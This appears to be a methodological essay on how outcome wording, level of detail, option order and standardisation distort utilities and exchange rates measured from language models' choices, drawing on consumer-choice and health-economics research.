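Comparing the answers for each order of the options could also help distinguish indifference from ambiguity. When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it often picks option A regardless of the outcome listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference, and they found that the utilities predict held-out choices much better after averaging over both orders. A model that interprets an outcome as a cold on one occasion and leukaemia on another should instead give varied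 answers even when the order stays the same. Both patterns produce a 50% win rate when the two orders are averaged, so researchers who want to study ambiguous outcomes should publish the results for each order separately.

### Consistency in consumer choice

Researchers who study what consumers choose have faced the same problem for decades. They often use a logit model, which predicts choices much as the Thurstonian model does:

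P(A over B) = 1 / ( 1 + e^( −λ × (V(A) − V(B)) ) )

V(A) and V(B) are the values of two products, and λ is a scale factor that is larger when a person chooses more consistently. The prediction depends only on λ multiplied by the values, so someone with mild preferences who chooses consistently looks the same as someone with strong preferences who chooses erratically.

In 1993, the marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a way to compare the preferences of two groups that may differ in how consistently they choose. The researcher fits both sets of choices with the same preferences but a separate consistency parameter, λ, for each group. If this fits about as well as giving each group its own preferences, the groups may differ only in consistency.

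*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the raw numbers can be. In the study, three language models chose between hotel rooms on behalf of a user. The 240 pairs of rooms varied in price, view, floor, minibar, cancellation terms, access to the hotel club and whether guests could use a smartphone. The researchers fitted a logit model to the choices and used the coefficients to calculate how much each language model would pay for each feature.

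| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for club access | 1.94 | 3.72 | 9.94 |
| Coefficient for price | −1.17 | −3.12 | −13.25 |
| Price the model would pay for club access, in Hong Kong dollars | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |

Gemini's coefficient for the club is five times as large as Llama's, but Gemini would pay less than half as much for it. Gemini's coefficients are larger partly because the features of the rooms predict its choices better. Economists prefer to compare ratios, such as the coefficient for the club divided by the one for price, because λ cancels out.

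Ratios don't fully solve the problem for fitted utilities. λ cancels from a ratio only when the same λ applies to every choice in the data. The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues gives each outcome its own variance, so an abstract outcome can be noisier than the outcomes around it.

### Splitting one outcome into four

Adding detail to an outcome set often means replacing one general outcome with several specific ones. For example, a researcher might replace "A child recovers from an illness" with recoveries from measles, malaria, pneumonia and cholera. The set then has a finer grain, which means it divides the possibilities into smaller parts.

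Suppose a set contains a bad outcome, a neutral one and a good one, with utilities of −2, 0 and 2. Researchers often standardise utilities by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If four specific versions that the model considers just as good replace the good outcome, the average rises from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation falls from 1.63 to 1.53.

| Outcome | Original utility | Standardised, three outcomes | Standardised, six outcomes |
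|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −2 | −1.22 | −1.96 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Good | 2 | 1.22 | 0.65 (each of four) |

The neutral outcome's utility drops from 0 to −0.65, although the model would make the same choices. Someone who read a negative number as dislike would wrongly conclude that the model now dislikes the outcome.

It is unclear how far this affects the utilities published by Mazeika and colleagues. Their reported utilities fall roughly between −3 and 3, as standardised numbers usually do, but the published description of their algorithm doesn't include a standardising step. Something has to set the unit, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. Anyone comparing utilities from different outcome sets would need to check how the code, which is public, sets the scale.

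The list used by Mazeika and colleagues divides some kinds of outcome more finely than others. Of the twenty outcomes they print, seven are things that "you" receive, from $10 to a furnished apartment in New York, while a single entry covers all the ways an asteroid could devastate the Earth. If the full list has a similar mix and the utilities are standardised, the zero point depends heavily on the utilities the model assigns to gifts.

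Splitting an outcome into more specific ones affects other statistics even when utilities aren't standardised. Suppose two models agree on the good outcome but disagree about which of the other two is worse, with utilities of −2, 0 and 2 for one model and 0, −2 and 2 for the other. The correlation between them is 0.50. Splitting the good outcome into four raises it to 0.71, because the point on which they agree now counts four times. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities. They used the same list of outcomes for every model, so the level of detail alone can't easily explain the trend, but a different list could make the models look much more or much less alike.

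Splitting an outcome into more detailed versions can also make a model look less coherent. Suppose a set has three clearly different outcomes, and the utilities correctly predict which one the model prefers in all three pairs. If one outcome is replaced by four equally good versions of it, the set has six outcomes and fifteen pairs, six of which compare those versions with each other. If the utilities predict those six correctly half the time and the other nine every time, accuracy drops from 100% to 80%.

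Studies that select outcomes by rank have a similar problem. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* offered models outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of their rankings. In the example above, the split moves the neutral outcome from the middle third to the bottom third.

### Unpacking in human judgment

Splitting changes only the researcher's arithmetic in these examples, but it can also change the answers people give. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, the idea that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it refers to. A description that lists some of the ways an event could happen reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook.

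In one experiment, Stanford students estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%), which together cover the same deaths but add up to 73%.

Leaf Van Boven and Nicholas Epley extended the idea from probability to evaluation in 2003. They found that people evaluated a category more extremely when the description listed some of its members, such as "asthma, lung cancer, throat cancer and all other respiratory diseases" instead of "all respiratory diseases". But Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that listing unusual examples can lower an estimate of probability, presumably because they draw attention away from the common ones.

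This suggests testing whether a language model gives the same value to "A person is harmed" and "A person suffers a bruise, a broken leg, a burn or some other harm." The second text is more detailed but describes the same set of events, so under the averaging rule both should have the same value. The list might reasonably change the model's estimate of which harms are likely. To allow for this, the experimenter could ask the model for the probability of each harm after each text and use several lists, some with serious injuries and others with mild ones.

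People's probability estimates also depend on how a question divides the possibilities, an effect known as partition dependence. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people about next week's weather. In one version, they asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day, which suggests two possibilities (it will be or it won't). In another, they asked for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The first version led to higher estimates, closer to one in two, while the second shifted them towards one in seven.

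The same thing happens with priorities. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that when people divide weight among the goals in a decision, they give a goal more total weight if the list splits it into several parts.

In a forced choice between two outcomes, a model sees only those two, so splitting a third outcome can't influence its answer. Splitting is more likely to matter when a model sees all the options together. In Raiyan's experiment with a shared budget, models divided $5 among Rokia, a general food fund and themselves. If the prompt had split the fund into separate programmes for grain, clean water and medicine, the three together might have received more than the fund's $1.28. The split could explain that increase without any change in how models value victims.

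### Small shifts and large exchange rates

Exchange rates can magnify an effect of wording. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues ask models about different quantities of a good, such as the lives of 10 or 1,000 people from one country. They then fit a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of units, and ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(1) is 0, b is the utility of a single unit. The slope is a, so each tenfold increase in quantity adds about 2.3 × a to the utility.

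If two goods have the same slope, the exchange rate between them depends only on the gap between their values of b:

exchange rate = e^( (b₁ − b₂) / a )

The exchange rate is the number of units of the second good that the model values as much as one unit of the first. If a more concrete description raises b by 1.15 and leaves a at 0.5, the exchange rate is multiplied by e^(1.15/0.5) = e^2.3, or about ten. The next table shows the multiplier for other shifts and slopes.

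| Shift in b | Multiplier if a = 0.25 | Multiplier if a = 0.5 | Multiplier if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.35 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1.15 | 99 | 10 | 3.2 |

The same shift has a much larger effect when the slope is small. A model that assigns nearly the same utility to ten lives and a thousand will have extreme exchange rates, because it takes a huge number of lives to make up for a slight difference in utility. The rate then reflects the model's insensitivity to numbers more than any strong preference between the goods.

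An exchange rate of ten to one also sounds more drastic than the choices that produce it. With a slope of 0.5, that rate corresponds to a utility gap of 1.15. If both outcomes have a variance of 1, the model picks the favoured outcome about 79% of the time when the quantities are equal. At the same slope, two outcomes at opposite ends of a scale from −3 to 3 would have an exchange rate of about 160,000 to one.

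This doesn't mean that wording caused the unequal rates between countries. Mazeika and colleagues describe those outcomes as numbers of units of some good, so changing the country leaves the level of detail the same. Wording could more easily have affected their comparison of famous people with "a middle-class American", because the level of detail varies there. The chart for that comparison runs from 0.00001 to 1,000, compared with 0.1 to 10 for countries, although fame and reputation must explain some of the difference.

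### When only the smallest number has a name

Concrete descriptions are easier to write for small quantities, since a text can name one child but can't reasonably name a hundred. If only the smallest quantity gets a concrete description, the slope and starting point of the curve change.

Suppose the utilities of saving 1, 10 and 100 children are 0, 1.15 and 2.30. Plotted against the natural log of the number of children, these lie on a line with a slope of 0.5. The researcher then gives the single child a name in the description, which raises the first utility to 0.60. The best-fitting line now has a slope of 0.37 and an intercept, b, of 0.50.

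Mazeika and colleagues drop a good from the analysis if the mean squared error of its curve is above 0.05. The altered curve has an error of only 0.02, so it would pass.

The distortion affects the larger numbers too. On the new curve, saving one child appears to be worth as much as saving 2.7 children did on the original, but saving 100 appears to be worth only as much as saving 82 did. The exchange rate moved in opposite directions at the two ends, even though the researcher changed only one description and the model's values for 10 and 100 children stayed the same. When two goods have different slopes, no single number can describe the exchange rate between them.

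### The view and the hotel club

The study of hotel rooms provides direct evidence that the amount of description can change a model's exchange rates. In a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues, hotel guests in Hong Kong valued club access at HK$437 on average. Reusens and colleagues found that all three models would pay much more. They suspected this was because the prompt described the club at greater length than most other features, mentioning extra services such as "breakfast and evening cocktails served in the panoramic restaurant".

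When they removed this clause, the amount each model would pay fell by almost half. They then added beautiful sunsets and boats owned by very famous people to the description of the harbour view. With these additions, Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay almost twice as much for the view, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B would pay more than four times as much.

The result for the club is more reliable than the result for the view. Swapping the order of the rooms changed Llama's willingness to pay for the view from HK$511 to HK$193, and GPT-4o's from HK$116 to HK$365. Gemini's amounts were much steadier, at HK$264 and HK$241. The amounts for the club varied by less than a fifth in every model, so the order is unlikely to explain a fall of almost half.

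A preference for longer options can't explain the fall either. Both rooms in a pair included the clause about breakfast and cocktails, because it came after the statement that the user has or does not have access to the club. The text about boats and sunsets appeared only for rooms with a harbour view and made those options longer.

The added text also contained information, such as the free breakfast, that should make a traveller willing to pay more for the club. But hotel clubs often include breakfast and drinks, so a model could have guessed this from the short description. It is hard to tell whether a fall of almost half is too large without knowing what each model assumed about the club. An experimenter could ask the models what they assumed, then test whether a plain list of the services and an enthusiastic description of the same services produce different results.

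On the curve above, if the slope is 0.5, a shift in b of only about 0.35 can halve an exchange rate. The robustness checks report only correlations, so they could easily miss a change that size.

Exchange rates also become unstable when the good used for payment has little effect on the model's choices. In another test, Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip and that the company would pay for everything. Gemini's estimated price for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562, almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Price had so little influence on Gemini's choices that dividing by the price coefficient gave an absurd estimate. Dividing by a very small slope a distorts exchange rates between lives in the same way.

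### Brief and full descriptions of health

Health economists have dealt with short and long descriptions for decades, because they need to value states of health that most people have never experienced. In a common method, the standard gamble, a person chooses between living in a given state of health and taking a treatment that could restore full health or kill them. Researchers vary the risk of death until the person has no preference between the two. If that happens at a 20% risk, the state has a value of 0.8.

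In 1984, Hilary Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues described the same health states to patients either in short points or as a first-person narrative. The values patients assigned to the states depended on the format. As with the findings about language models, the cause is ambiguous, because a narrative can add information as well as vividness.

Many health economists now use a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D, which describes every health state at the same level of detail, with one short line each for mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. It leaves out other aspects of health, such as sight and hearing. Researchers have found that adding a sixth line can change the value of a state even when the original five lines stay the same.

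Uniform descriptions make states easier to compare, but the values still depend on the form of description. A more detailed questionnaire could give different values, and consistent answers to the short version would not reveal the difference.

Health economists address the problem of splitting by fixing the scale with two reference states, giving full health a value of 1 and death a value of 0. Adding four more kinds of back pain to the list doesn't change either value. Researchers could do the same with language models, for instance by setting the utility of one clearly described bad outcome to 0 and of one good outcome to 1. In the earlier example, the neutral outcome would then have a value of 0.5 both before and after the split. Researchers would need many comparisons involving the two reference outcomes, because an error in either would change every other value.

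### One level of detail throughout

The simplest way to limit these problems is to write every outcome at the same level of detail. A researcher could require each text to state what happens, who is affected and how many people that is, in 10 to 15 words. This would stop a model from favouring an outcome just because its description is more detailed than the rest.

It is difficult to apply a single level of detail to a list of outcomes as varied as that of Mazeika and colleagues. Fifteen words can describe a kayak quite precisely, but not a fall in global poverty. The choice of level is also arbitrary, and a model's ranking could change if the researcher rewrote every outcome in 50 words. Rewriting a random sample of the outcomes at a second level and refitting the utilities would show how much the level affects the ranking.

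### Several versions of each outcome

A researcher can also write several versions of each outcome, with different names, places and phrasing, and average their utilities. The variation between versions gives a margin of error for the wording. Suppose the utilities of an outcome's versions have a standard deviation of 0.3. With one version of each outcome, a gap of 0.2 between two outcomes could easily be due to wording. With nine versions of each, the standard error of each average falls to 0.1 and that of the gap to about 0.14, so wording could still easily explain a gap of 0.2.

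The versions must count as one outcome when the researcher standardises the utilities. Otherwise, writing more versions would recreate the problem of splitting.

The main drawback of including several versions of each outcome is the number of comparisons required. Mazeika and colleagues use about 2N × log₂(N) pairs for N outcomes. With five versions each of 500 outcomes, N is 2,500, and the number of pairs rises from 8,965 to about 56,400. At 20 answers per pair, the total rises from about 180,000 answers to more than 1.1 million.

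The researcher can avoid collecting more answers by picking one of the five versions at random each time the model answers. The mean then covers all five wordings, but the fitted variance combines differences between versions with ordinary inconsistency, so the researcher should record which version the model saw each time.

This check matters most for exchange rates. If five wordings of the same comparison give rates of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 20, their geometric mean is about 5.6, but the range is more informative. It shows that the model consistently favours one good and that the strength of the preference depends largely on the wording.

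### Life stories with varied details

The third approach gives every outcome a rich description and varies particular details at random. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with people in the United States. For each question, respondents read about two completed lives, usually described in three to five paragraphs each, and chose the one they would prefer to live. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, and GPT-5.4 answered the same questions.

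The researchers started with 28 basic stories and varied five details independently. The age at death ranged from 60 to 90, household income ranged from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the person's job, and the year of birth varied. Some stories included a sentence about hardship at work, and some included one about good health before the final illness.

Each basic story appears with many randomly varied combinations of incomes, ages and added sentences. The researchers can then estimate the effect of one detail while holding the rest of the story constant, including its characters and style. A simple comparison between "A person is harmed" and a full story can't isolate a detail in this way. The researchers express each effect as a ratio to the effect of income, which removes differences in consistency.

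Consistency differed a great deal. On average, when people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time. The correlation between first and second answers was 0.49 for people and 0.83 for GPT-5.4 when it answered immediately. The coefficient for length of life was 84% larger for the model than for people, but the model also responded more strongly to income. The ratio gives a smaller difference:

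| GPT-5.4 compared with people | Value of a longer life, relative to income | Cost of hardship at work, relative to income |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 45% higher | 31% lower |
| Answer after reasoning | 127% higher | 75% higher |

Only the 127% difference is clearly too large to be due to chance. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to choose as a person would, so the results may not reflect its own preferences.

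For research on abstract and concrete descriptions, the most interesting part of the design is a filler sentence that Abdel Haq and colleagues added at random and consider unrelated to their main question. Like the padding described earlier, it could show whether length alone makes GPT-5.4 more likely to choose a life, and the choices needed for this test already exist.

Results from detailed descriptions may not apply to short ones, because a sentence that has little effect in a four-paragraph story might have a large effect when added to a four-word outcome. With only 28 basic stories, the researchers also couldn't separate the effects of family, friends, career and cause of death, which don't vary independently.

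Varying each detail independently would work well for outcomes about people, such as rescues and injuries, where a researcher can change a name, an age, a vivid phrase and a filler sentence. It is less suitable for a broad list that also includes interest rates and newly discovered species, because those outcomes have few details in common. For such a list, using several versions of each outcome and two fixed reference points would be more practical, even if it shows less about which detail changed the model's answer.
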